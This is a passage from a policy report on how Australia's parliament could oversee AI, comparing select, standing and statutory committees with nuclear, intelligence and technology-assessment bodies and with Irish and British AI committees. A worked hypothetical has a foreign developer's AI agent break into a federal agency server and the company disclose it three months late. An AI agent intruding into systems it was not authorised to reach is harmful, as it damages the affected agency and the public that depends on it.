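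The same law makes it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence, which would help a whistleblower in Australia. A former employee who testifies by video from California has less protection, because an American court may not apply Australian privilege.

The committee's best route to documents held abroad is through the regulator, which can make cooperation a condition of doing business in Australia. The AI safety act could let the committee ask the regulator to make a particular demand of a company. The regulator would then have to either share the company's answer with the committee in private or explain why it refused to make the demand. The regulator should keep the final decision, because a committee of politicians could otherwise pursue a company for political reasons.

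### Independence and questioning in 2026

The 2026 inquiry is a recent test of whether a committee can properly scrutinise AI companies and the government, and critics had doubts about its scrutiny of both.

Before the committee sent its October letter to the prime minister, his office checked and marked a copy, according to Senator Pocock. The news agency AAP said it saw the marked copy, in a report carried by The Queenslander. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock complained that the chair had no time to consider changes, and feared that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing genuine scrutiny.

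Briskey and her co-chair, Duniam, insisted the committee was working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench members, and described the aim as "getting above politics". She said members had reached a consensus on the letter, although some disagreed with the overall approach.

The marked copy is good evidence that the prime minister's office saw the advice in advance and commented on it, but it does not show that the committee changed a recommendation as a result. Committees sometimes have sound reasons to check a fact with officials before publishing, but here the prime minister's own adviser was marking advice meant for the prime minister. Duniam, who belongs to the opposition, supported the letter, which makes it less likely that the government simply dictated its contents.

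The houses' rules generally forbid showing a committee's unpublished drafts to outsiders without its permission. The resolution creating a permanent committee could also require any draft sent to a minister's office to go to every committee member at the same time, and the office's comments to be published with the final version. Ministers could still correct mistakes, and the public could see what they had tried to change.

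*Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that Walsh, an AI researcher, wrote in the Guardian on 7 October that it was disappointing the committee "didn't lob a few harder questions" at OpenAI's Jason Kwon. When Walsh appeared as a witness two weeks later, Duniam demanded to know why he had not given the committee the tough questions he thought it needed.

Duniam had a point, since anyone could send the inquiry a submission. But members should not need a professor to volunteer questions before they interview a leading AI company. A permanent committee with its own technical advisers could have prepared its own questions and called Walsh before Kwon. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used a better order at its October hearing, questioning former staff first, then the companies, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior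 officials.

Lack of time may explain much of the difference. Parliament created the Australian inquiry on 20 August, and it had to report by 30 November. That gave it 102 days, or about eight for each of the 13 areas of focus that Webb and colleagues count, including time to set up the committee and write the report. Submissions closed on 14 September, before the Medicare breach became public.

### Promoting AI and scrutinising it

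According to Telecompaper, the 2026 inquiry's final report backed data centres and frontier training while calling for national standards. A permanent committee on "sovereign AI" would repeatedly have to strike this balance between promoting AI and scrutinising it.

Pocock thought the promotional side had won. CPA quotes him as saying that Labor and the Coalition seemed "hellbent" on facilitating investment and training by American companies. He thought the majority's recommendations omitted several subjects that worry the public or addressed them too weakly. His proposals included a 5% levy on data centre revenue and a pause on approving data centres until strict rules were in place. The majority had reason to prefer a milder approach, since investors might go elsewhere during a pause.

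His criticism of the major parties' "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'" is harder to dismiss. Trading permission to train models in Australia for safety conditions only works if companies believe Australia might refuse. If the members who set the conditions are also publicly eager for the investment, the companies have good reason to think Australia won't refuse.

Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, made a related complaint in The Point, the Australia Institute think tank's publication. She wrote that members had given AI companies "free rein to advertise" at a hearing. She argued that policymakers asked what Australia must do to attract these companies when they should have asked how the products would be made safe.

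There is a reasonable case for one committee to cover both investment and safety, because decisions about each affect the other. Members who considered only safety might recommend conditions that drove away the only developer willing to accept inspections, while members who considered only investment might welcome a data centre without asking what models would be trained there. A joint committee also has to compete for the time of politicians who already sit on several others.

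The case against having one committee both promote AI and oversee its safety is that promotion tends to win. Members can take credit for a new data centre and its jobs more easily than for preventing an accident. Critics made a similar complaint about the US Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Members who have spent two years persuading a company to invest will also be reluctant to recommend that the regulator withdraw that company's main product.

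It would be better to make scrutiny the committee's only job and leave industry policy to the parliament's existing committees on industry and the economy. The AI committee could still examine an investment agreement that affected safety, for instance if ministers had weakened an audit condition to win a data centre. It could also examine the risk of losing access to a foreign model, which concerns national capability but is also a safety problem for any hospital that relies on the model.

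Even a remit confined to safety needs limits. Newland was more concerned that talk of future systems escaping human control was drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. She said the committee's questioning had left out fake sexualised images, which abusers use to humiliate and coerce women, and discrimination in employment and housing. A committee that took on every harm involving AI would end up with another list of 13 subjects, but one that considered only frontier models would miss problems that matter to far more people today.

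A workable remit would cover the frontier developers, the regulator, the AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI, along with any AI harm that existing regulators had each left to someone else. For example, the eSafety Commissioner already deals with fake sexualised images, so the committee would take up that subject only if it found a gap in her powers.

### How often do governments follow a committee's advice?

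British governments accepted about 40% of the recommendations made by seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010, and implemented a similar proportion. These figures come from *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, the best-known study of how governments respond to committee recommendations. Recommendations for small changes did better, but around a third of those for significant changes also succeeded.

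An acceptance rate is a crude measure of a committee's influence, because a committee can raise it by recommending what ministers already plan to do. The Australian inquiry's support for a safety regulator would count as a success, although it came two weeks after the prime minister had promised one. The rate also misses some kinds of influence. Russell and Benton's interviews suggested that officials prepare policies more carefully when they expect a committee to question them, and that governments sometimes adopt an idea years after rejecting it.

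Those seven committees were permanent, so they had time to press the government for an answer. The British figure may therefore be too optimistic for a temporary committee such as the 2026 inquiry.

The reply to the 2024 Senate inquiry on AI would be difficult to score because the Australian Government grouped its answers by subject. One part covered twelve recommendations on safety and regulation from the interim report, the final report and Pocock's comments.

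The Senate expects the government to reply within three months, but this reply took sixteen, partly because the industry department had to consult 21 other agencies. The reply appeared in April 2026, after the government had settled its policy in the National AI Plan of December 2025. The Senate committee's advice may have influenced that plan, but senators got no formal answer before the government made its decision.

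Standing committees have also waited a long time for government replies. A House of Representatives committee tabled its report on AI and other technology at work in February 2025 (Australian House of Representatives, *‘The Future of Work’ report released*, 2025). The Australian Government (2026) replied in March 2026, about thirteen months later, although the House expects a reply within six. The reply thanks the "former" committee because an election had intervened. A standing committee can press for a late reply only while it exists, and its successor may have new members with other priorities.

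In recent years the government has responded to a number of old committee reports only by stating, in a standard sentence, that too much time has passed for a substantive response to be appropriate.

An act could set a shorter deadline for government replies to the AI committee. Britain's two months would be reasonable because the technology changes quickly. The act should also require a separate answer to each recommendation, with a date for carrying out any the government accepts. If the reply were late, the minister would have to appear before the committee to explain why. Ministers could still reject every recommendation, but they would have to do so before public attention faded.

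### An incident disclosed three months late

Suppose a foreign developer learns on 1 March that its AI agent has broken into a server at an Australian federal agency, and tells the government on 1 June. By then Australia has an AI safety regulator, and the next election is at least a year away.

If parliament relies on select committees, no committee would exist on 1 June. Someone would have to draft terms of reference, and both houses would have to be sitting to vote on them. The 2026 inquiry held its hearing with OpenAI about seven weeks after it was created. At that speed, a committee created by 15 June would question the company around the start of August. If parliament began its winter break before the vote, the hearing would probably not happen until late September.

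A standing committee with the power to start its own inquiries could write to the agency and the company on 2 June, ask for documents within two weeks and hold a hearing before the end of the month. Without that power, it would have to wait for a referral, perhaps from the minister responsible for the attacked agency.

A statutory committee could move as quickly, and the act could give it better information. The act might require the regulator to tell members about any late report within seven days, which would mean a private briefing by 8 June on how the agent got in and whether the flaw still existed. The committee could then decide which questions were safe to ask in public.

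| | Select committee | Standing committee | Statutory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demand for documents | Mid-June, or August if parliament is not sitting | Within days, if it can start its own inquiries | Within days |
| Public hearing with the company | Early August to late September | Late June | Late June, after a private briefing |
| From the agency and the regulator | Emails, logs and a timeline | The same | The same, plus classified assessments if the act allows |
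| From the company's Australian office | Its staff and the documents it holds, by summons if necessary | The same | The same |
| From the company's head office | Whatever it volunteers | Whatever it volunteers | Whatever it volunteers, plus what the regulator has obtained and can share |
| Checking that promises were kept | Not possible after the final report | Until the next election | Every year, if the act requires a report |

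The times are estimates, apart from the seven weeks. They assume a cooperative agency, and ministers could slow any of the three by arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest.

The committee could mostly compel evidence about the Australian side, such as when the agency received the notice, who read it and how long it took to reach a minister. The company's reasons for waiting from March to June would be in messages between staff at its head office, which the committee could not obtain by summons. The regulator might obtain those messages by threatening the company's access to Australian customers, and it should ask for them before the public hearing. The company would then answer questions knowing that the regulator could check its account against the messages.

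## How have parliaments overseen nuclear, intelligence and other technical fields?

Parliaments have often had to oversee subjects that most of their members did not understand or could not discuss in public. The United States gave one committee of Congress almost complete control of atomic energy. Australia and Britain let small committees see secret material, within limits that ministers largely control. France, Germany and Finland have permanent bodies that advise members on technology, as the United States did until 1995.

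Each oversight body can usefully be compared on its legal powers, what it could see, what it changed, and why it lasted or failed. Committees with a right to information and their own expert staff have sometimes had great influence, but one of them used it to promote the industry it should have been checking. An important difference with AI is that private, foreign companies control most frontier systems. Governments owned or controlled most nuclear and intelligence work, so legislators could question their own officials about it.

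### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946 the US Congress passed an act creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the country's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The inquiry into the September 2001 terrorist attacks later suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, so the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes its history.

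The committee's powers were unusually broad:

- The agency had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so members heard about plans before officials had settled them. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work.
- Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which could send its own version to both houses. If the houses passed different versions, committee members negotiated the compromise.
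- From 1951 some decisions, such as sharing restricted nuclear data with another country, had to wait before the committee for 30 days. Members could use that time to block them.
- Its senators held the hearings on people nominated to run the agency.

Members of the joint committee could see material that the rest of Congress could not. Senator Stuart Symington had served for 18 years on the committee that oversees the armed forces, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee also had about 20 staff, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

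The committee was fairly passive for its first three years and became dominant only when its members began to insist on their rights. When Lewis Strauss, who chaired the agency in the mid-1950s, withheld information by claiming it was confidential advice to the president, members fought him until he left. His successor won confirmation after assuring them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

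Admirers credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, the survival of the first nuclear submarine despite opposition from admirals, and most of the civilian nuclear power programme. Green and Rosenthal concluded in 1961 that without the committee the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy. This is strong evidence of influence, but nearly all of these examples involve the committee promoting a programme, so they provide little evidence of how well members checked its safety.

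### From oversight to promotion

The committee's members wanted more nuclear power. They urged a cautious agency to expand, defended the agency against the committee that controlled spending, and ignored the president's budget limits. Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the agency did. This confusion left members badly placed to investigate those policies later.

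The agency had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. As commercial reactors spread, critics objected to this double role, and in 1974 Congress replaced the agency with two bodies. One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator that now keeps resident inspectors at power plants. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the committee the following year.

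Secrecy probably made the committee easier to abolish. Its monopoly on information had given it power over other members of Congress, who mostly deferred to it, but had also left them little basis for judging its work. According to a 1974 White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members felt poorly informed about nuclear matters, despite the committee's many unclassified reports. Meanwhile, other committees had been taking over parts of its work.

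Congress kept its right to information after the joint committee ended. The law reproduced in OpenJurist's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* requires the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep all the relevant committees "fully and currently informed". Congress used the same words when it set up its intelligence committees in the 1970s, although the Congressional Research Service wondered whether they still had the same force. An AI safety act could reasonably include this duty without giving one committee a monopoly.

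### Australia's intelligence committee

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security oversees Australia's intelligence agencies under the Intelligence Services Act 2001. It has up to 13 members, and the government must have a majority. Taylor (2025), in *A critical juncture*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes it as the only part of parliament that routinely deals with classified national security information. (The new defence committee, which had not yet started when Taylor wrote, is meant to do so too.)

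The committee reviews the agencies' spending and administration, but the act bars it from reviewing much of their other work. The Parliament of Australia's *Functions of the Committee* lists the limits as of June 2022. The committee could not review particular operations, past, current or planned. It also could not review the agencies' sources, methods or intelligence priorities, or any activity that did not affect an Australian person. It could review information from a foreign government only if that government agreed.

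A separate official, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, has strong powers to examine operations. In November 2025, parliament passed a law (Parliament of Australia, *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025*, 2025) that lets the committee ask the Inspector-General to look into whether an agency acted legally and properly. According to the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 15, 2025-26*, the Inspector-General can decline, and can withhold a written reply that would harm security, defence or foreign relations. Taylor called an earlier version of this plan "probably the least worst of options", but warned that the reply might contain none of the findings.

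The same law extends the committee's oversight from six agencies to ten and lets it review national security bills without a minister's referral. An official review had recommended the wider remit in 2017. Two earlier bills to expand oversight lapsed when elections were called, so the change took eight years.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security does most of its work in private. Its *Committee Activities During the Review Period* counts 28 meetings and briefings in 2024–25, of which four were public hearings. The committee chose AI as one of the subjects of its review of the agencies' 2022–23 financial year. It launched that review in September 2023, held classified hearings in April and May 2024, and reported in February 2025, nineteen months after the financial year had ended. The agencies may already have replaced the AI systems covered by the report, so the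 delay may matter more for AI than for staffing or accounts.

Lack of staff is part of the problem. Members normally rely on their own advisers to read submissions and suggest questions, but on this committee those advisers cannot see classified papers. An official review in 2024 proposed giving the chair and deputy chair one extra assistant each, with top clearances and on loan from the policy or intelligence agencies. It also proposed a panel of technology advisers independent of the agencies. Taylor supported both ideas and also wanted outside experts on other subjects. The Strategist's *Further reforms required for parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies* (2025) raised doubts about the borrowed staff. An official who expects to return to an agency has a reason not to embarrass it.

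### How much is a perfect acceptance rate worth?

The committee appears unusually successful at changing bills. Moulds (2017) found in *Committees of Influence* that it made 109 recommendations on counter-terrorism bills in 2014 and 2015. The government accepted all of them, and they led to 63 amendments. In the University College London study of seven British committees, the government accepted about 40% of recommendations.

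Some of the amendments mattered greatly to the people affected. Under a 2015 bill, dual nationals could lose their Australian citizenship for terrorist conduct overseas. After the committee's inquiry, the government changed the bill to require that the person intended the conduct, to exclude children under 14, and to set out rights to have the loss reviewed.

Moulds gives several reasons for this success. Members with security clearances could discuss the agencies' real concerns in private, where nobody lost face by giving way. But both major parties also wanted tough laws, and no smaller party had a seat. A government might even have drafted its bills more harshly than it needed to, expecting to soften them in return for the Opposition's support. The number of accepted recommendations would then overstate the committee's power. GetUp's director made a similar point about a later bill in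 *controversial espionage laws fail to protect democratic rights*, arguing that the bill would remain a grave threat to democracy even if the government adopted all 60 of the committee's recommendations.

Public participation also declined somewhat. In 2005 a Senate committee that worked mostly in public received 294 submissions on a counter-terrorism bill in under three weeks. The intelligence committee received about 50 on the citizenship bill in just over two months.

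The government has been slower to act on oversight. In February 2022 the committee reported on one of the bills that would have expanded scrutiny of the agencies. The bill lapsed two months later, and the Attorney-General's Department eventually gave the government's standard reply that too much time had passed to respond to the report.

The package of cyber security bills that the government introduced on 9 October 2024 is a more encouraging example for AI. Its measures included requiring some businesses to report ransom payments to hackers and creating a board to review serious cyber incidents. The committee took 64 submissions, held two days of hearings and reported on 18 November. It recommended that the reporting duty cover an incident only to the extent that it related to the business's operations in Australia, and that the government reduce duplicate reports. The committee already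 knew the subject and answered these questions in under six weeks. An AI incident reporting bill would raise much the same ones.

That speed has a drawback. Taylor thinks the committee gets too many bills that have little to do with intelligence, such as one on transport security, and so has less time to oversee the agencies. The automatic referral of AI bills proposed in 2025 would probably put an AI committee in the same position.

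### Britain's intelligence committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may examine operations as well as spending, administration and policy, so its formal remit is wider than the Australian committee's. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* gives it nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the Opposition, each house appoints its own members, and the committee chooses its chair from among them.

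The act allows the committee to consider a particular operation if the prime minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information. Otherwise, the committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over and that the matter is of significant national interest.

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2015) said its members routinely saw highly classified material. It had an independent secretariat, an investigator, and access to legal, technical and financial experts. But in 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees earlier than it wanted to, because the government would not let it question some of the officers involved. It published what it had found and said it could not produce an authoritative account.

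Publication is the committee's other weak point. The committee must send every report to the prime minister first and leave out anything the prime minister considers harmful to the agencies' work. It must state in the published version whether anything has been removed. But the act sets no deadline for the prime minister to clear a report. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in Britain. He did not clear it before the December election, and because there was no committee for months afterwards, the report was not published until July 2020.

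That same month, Johnson's preferred candidate for chair lost to another Conservative, Julian Lewis, who had the votes of the opposition members. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months, but he remained chair. The members had used their right to choose a chair against the prime minister's wishes, even though he had nominated all of them.

The committee's clearest effect on the law came after the American contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 leaked details of mass surveillance programmes that the committee had not told the public about. The committee investigated and, in March 2015, recommended replacing the existing surveillance laws with a single new act. Two other reviews reached similar conclusions, and Parliament passed such an act in 2016.

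The committee has existed since 1994, but The Strategist reports that it recently warned of an "oversight crisis", and that its chair objected to its office sitting inside the Cabinet Office, which it oversees. The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the prime minister. An AI committee with staff in the prime minister's department, beside the Office of AI, would have the same problem.

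### Australia's new defence committee

Australia now also has a statutory defence committee, which copies much of the intelligence committee's design. Parliamentary inquiries recommended one in 2018 and 2023. The government introduced a bill in 2024, but it failed in the Senate that July because the parties could not agree on who should sit on the committee. The Opposition wanted only government and Opposition members, while the Greens wanted guaranteed seats for the crossbench.

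The government reintroduced almost the same bill in October 2025, and parliament passed it on 4 March 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Parliament passes legislation to establish Defence committee* (2026). The act is now in force. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence came into existence on 13 March, according to its *Role of the Committee*, and first met on 12 May (Parliament of Australia, *Inaugural Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence commences its new oversight role*, 2026). Labor senator Deborah O'Neill chairs the committee, and Liberal senator Dave Sharma is deputy chair. It is too early to judge what the committee will change.

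Its powers are the most recent that an Australian parliament has given a committee of this sort. Under the bill, as described in the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 23, 2025-26*, the committee could examine spending, strategy, equipment and military operations without waiting for a referral. It could also order people to give evidence or produce documents, and refusing would be a crime with a maximum penalty of six months in prison, a fine of A$9,900, or both.

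This looks tougher than the contempt process that other committees rely on. But the attorney-general must agree to any prosecution, so the government would decide whether to prosecute an official who refused to answer questions about the government. The act also sets conditions for using the power, so a witness could ask a court to cancel an order, and a large technology company could afford to do that every time.

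The committee also needs a minister's authorisation to demand protected information or publish it in a report. A minister can issue a certificate to stop a person outside the defence agencies from giving evidence.

The bill was vague about private companies. It treated individual contractors as staff of the defence agencies, but the Australian Parliamentary Library could not tell which rules would apply to the directors and employees of a company that sold weapons to those agencies. Its definition of protected information did not mention trade secrets, although witnesses could prevent the committee from publishing what they said in private. These gaps may cause little trouble, because the main witnesses will be defence officials. But company employees would be among the main witnesses before an AI committee, so an act would have to settle which rules apply to them and how trade secrets are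 treated.

The Australian Greens' *Labor and Liberals create a secret AUKUS committee to hide hard truths* (2026) objected that the prime minister had an effective veto over membership and that the committee would exclude critics. (AUKUS is Australia's agreement with Britain and the United States to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.) The bill said it was desirable for the committee to reflect the parties in parliament, but did not guarantee the crossbench a seat. Agencies may speak more freely to a small group from the major parties, but there is a risk that no member will ask difficult questions.

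### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Access to secrets is of limited use to members who cannot interpret them. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974, to study technical subjects for congressional committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. The office had no say over laws or agencies. The government had to give it information, but it relied on the willingness of companies and researchers to talk.

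By the 1990s, the US Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around US$22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. It produced some 750 reports in its lifetime. For a major study, it assembled a panel of scientists, companies and campaigners, then set out the options without recommending one. This helped members of both parties trust the work, but a full study often took 18 months or more.

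Some reports had a visible effect. In 1983 the office found very little evidence that lie detectors could screen employees reliably, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them for screening. A 1984 paper had a more hostile reception. It concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be the basis of policy, at a time when President Reagan was promoting such a defence. Some Republicans came to see the office as biased towards the Democrats, who controlled the House from the office's opening until 1995 and so chaired the House committees that requested studies.

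Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own costs. The Office of Technology Assessment was an easy target because it was small, its reports often arrived after members had voted, and few voters had heard of it. Congress stopped its funding, and it closed in September 1995. The 1972 act that created the office is still law, so Congress could reopen it just by funding it. In 2019 the House included US$6 million for this in a spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

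The closure is a useful warning about statutory protection. An act can guarantee that a body exists without guaranteeing that it has any staff.

### France, Germany and Finland

Three European parliaments found cheaper arrangements, and all of them have lasted longer than the American office.

| | France: OPECST | Germany: TAB | Finland: Committee for the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1983, by an act | 1990, by a decision of parliament | 1993, permanent since 2000 |
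| Who does the work | 18 members from each house, with a council of scientists to advise them | Researchers at an institute in Karlsruhe, under contract | 17 members of parliament |
| Who chooses the subjects | The leadership of either house, or a committee | The parties, by consensus | The committee, which also answers the government's report on the future |
| Access | Most government documents, and visits to public bodies | Published research and willing experts | A Finnish committee's normal right to government information |

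Members of parliament write the reports of OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices. They can inspect public bodies and, if they meet resistance, ask for the powers of a formal committee of inquiry for up to six months. The office's best-known success came after protests had stopped the search for a place to bury nuclear waste. Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy, held hearings for the office and reported in 1990. The following year parliament passed a law, still known by his name, requiring 15 years of research before any decision on permanent disposal.

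A report written by a member was much easier to turn into law because its author could argue for it in the chamber. But members also bring their political views to the work. French anti-nuclear groups have long accused the office of favouring the industry, much as Common Cause accused the American joint committee.

The German parliament contracts an outside institute to run its technology assessment office, TAB, so scientists write the reports and parliament does not have to employ them. The office costs around €2 million a year and works on subjects that all the parties have agreed to. This rule makes it hard for any party to dismiss TAB as the other side's tool, but the office will struggle to start work quickly on anything controversial. Its most widely read report, from 2011, described what would happen to hospitals, water and food supplies in a long power cut, and emergency planners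 still refer to it.

The Finnish committee looks furthest ahead and has the least power over present decisions. It rarely deals with bills. Once in each parliamentary term, the government must send parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee writes the reply. It also commissions its own studies, such as a 2013 survey of 100 technologies that could transform society. Its effect on policy is hard to trace, and it may have lasted partly because ministers have little reason to abolish it. A committee like this could consider what Australia should do if AI replaced most office work, but it would be less useful for responding to an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a government server.

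### What transfers to private, foreign AI

The American duty to keep a committee fully and currently informed worked because the agency under that duty owned the plants and the nuclear material, and any private contractors running a site worked for the government. An Australian act could put the same duty on the AI safety regulator, the AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI, but none of them owns a frontier model. In the Medicare case, a committee with this right would still have heard nothing until September, when the officials did. The duty's usefulness therefore depends on the reporting rules that apply to the companies.

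AI secrets, such as training methods, also often belong to developers rather than the government. A minister can decide to show a committee a classified file because the government owns it, but passing on a developer's training methods means sharing someone else's property, and a security clearance gives members no right to it. The 2025 intelligence bill offers a model that would suit AI, since it left members free to see confidential commercial information but barred the committee from unreasonably disclosing it in reports.

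In another respect, AI is easier to oversee than atomic weapons were. Nobody outside the government could test a hydrogen bomb, so other members of Congress had to take the joint committee's word. Thousands of independent researchers use commercial AI models every day, and anyone can examine a model with published weights. A committee can ask these researchers whether a developer's public claims are true. They can't help with unreleased models, though, so a private briefing from the regulator would be most valuable there.

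The proposal to give security agencies early access to models could create a gap between committees. If the Australian Signals Directorate tested a model, the intelligence committee could review the cost but perhaps not the test, which might count as an operational method. A new AI committee might have no access either, because drafters could easily copy the rule in the defence committee's act that forbids it to do anything within the intelligence committee's functions. The Inspector-General could still check that the test was lawful, but that would not establish whether the model is safe for the public. An AI act should specify which committee receives the results.

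The risk of capture also applies to an AI committee, even though the American committee mostly dealt with a public agency. Its members could become promoters without being corrupt, because they believed in the technology, worked closely for years with the people who ran it, and heard little from anyone else with access to the facts. Chet Holifield joined in 1946 and stayed for 28 years, which made him very knowledgeable but also committed to decisions he had helped to make. Limiting members to two or three parliamentary terms would reduce this problem but lose some expertise. Sharing the regulator's reports with other committees would have a smaller drawback, and would allow a health or industry committee to notice what the specialists had come to accept.

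Expertise is probably the easiest thing to copy. Australia's parliament has a library that writes good guides to bills, but no technology assessment office. A German-style contract would cost between A$3 million and A$4 million a year. The old American timetable would not suit AI, because an 18-month study could describe models no longer in use. A small permanent team could write short notes within weeks and pay a university for the longer studies. Both major parties and the crossbench should help choose what the team studies, so that a change of government gives no one a reason to close it.

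## How do other legislatures oversee AI today?

Ireland has a parliamentary committee that deals only with AI. Britain, Canada, the European Parliament and the US Congress divide the subject among committees that also have other work. Neither arrangement has yet shown much power to change the law. Ireland now has roughly the independent AI office that its committee asked for, but the government sent the bill to a different committee, and other groups had made the same request.

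Each comparison with Australia is imperfect. The EU gives the job of supervising frontier developers to the European Commission's AI Office, not to Irish regulators. Britain has no AI safety act for a committee to monitor. Of the five legislatures, only Congress has direct legal power over most of the leading developers.

### Ireland's committee on AI

Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has members from both houses of parliament, the Oireachtas. Its task is to examine Ireland's approach to AI and recommend changes, according to the law firm William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. It began hearings in June 2025 and published its first interim report that December, after seven public meetings.

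The committee made 85 recommendations from seven meetings. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, they include a citizens' assembly on AI, a national register of AI risks, and a rule that online platforms switch off by default the recommender systems that choose what each user sees next. The committee also asked to become permanent.

The committee's main findings on regulation concerned Ireland's planned National AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to name the authorities that will enforce it and a single point of contact. Ireland left enforcement to its existing regulators and planned the office to coordinate them. The office was to be part of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. The committee wanted it to have enough independence, money and technical staff to avoid conflicts of interest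 with the state's own use of AI. It also wanted Ireland to treat the EU act as a "minimum baseline" and not try to weaken it.

In October 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the committee that the AI office should be an independent body with its own budget and commissioner, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025). The committee recommended most of this in its second interim report, on 9 June 2026. According to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), which draws on RTÉ's coverage, the report makes 39 recommendations, the main one being a standalone state agency with a separate budget.

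### The bill went to another committee

Eight days later the Irish government approved a bill that made the AI office an independent statutory body. The committee's June report may have had little to do with this, since the bill had 139 sections and officials must have drafted most of them before the report came out. The December report may have had more influence. The government does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to either report, so the act is the closest thing to an answer.

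The committee on AI did not examine the bill before its publication. The enterprise minister sent the outline to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in January, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by the parliament's researchers (Lynch and Davis, 2026). That committee held hearings on four days between February and May. At the last hearing, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned that the planned oversight was not independent enough (IHREC, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026). The civil liberties council had made much the same point to the committee on AI seven months earlier.

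The enterprise committee had still not published its findings on 23 June, the day before the lower house, the Dáil, debated the bill's general principles. Lynch and Davis had also run out of time to compare other EU countries' arrangements in as much detail as they had planned. The Dáil nevertheless finished the debate in one day, as McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* notes. The president signed the act on 21 July, 32 days after the bill was published. An EU deadline at the start of August explains the hurry, but members had known about it for two years.

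The committee on AI did not get everything it wanted. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) describes the act as a technical measure that adds nothing to companies' duties under EU law. Companies therefore face only the minimum baseline for now, although the government promised further legislation in the autumn. The new office is legally separate from the enterprise ministry, but one of its functions is to "drive AI innovation and adoption", which is also part of the ministry's job.

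In June the prime minister, Micheál Martin, appointed Naoise Ó Cearúil, who had spent several years in the AI industry, as the committee's new chair (Fianna Fáil, *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That October, *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) reported a claim that some members had tried to weaken the third interim report before it was final, which suggests that a dedicated committee is as open to political pressure as any other.

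Like Australia, Ireland has to regulate companies whose investment it wants. In November, music industry witnesses told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad thought Ireland regulated AI lightly because it relied on technology companies. The committee planned to question the enterprise department about this, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026).

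### Britain's many committees

No British committee deals only with AI, but many have studied it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights named four others that had done so in its September 2026 report, including a House of Lords committee on AI weapons. It argued that its own remit, which cuts across government departments, suited a technology with so many uses.

Its inquiry took fourteen months and included over 70 written submissions and ten hearings, with law professor Karen Yeung as special adviser. Members concluded that British law mostly applies to AI only once someone deploys it. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that is too dangerous.

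The bill they want is closer to the broad act Australia abandoned in 2025 than to its current plan for frontier developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Parliament would ban some uses of AI, after a public consultation on which ones.
- Other high-risk systems would need approval in advance.
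- Everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, would have to take reasonable steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duty would vary with their role and the seriousness of the risk.
- Organisations would have to tell people when they use AI that could significantly affect them.
- A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish breaches.

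Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations and highlights a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The committee also demands "meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions. An official who approves a computer's recommendation without the time or information to question it would not satisfy that requirement.

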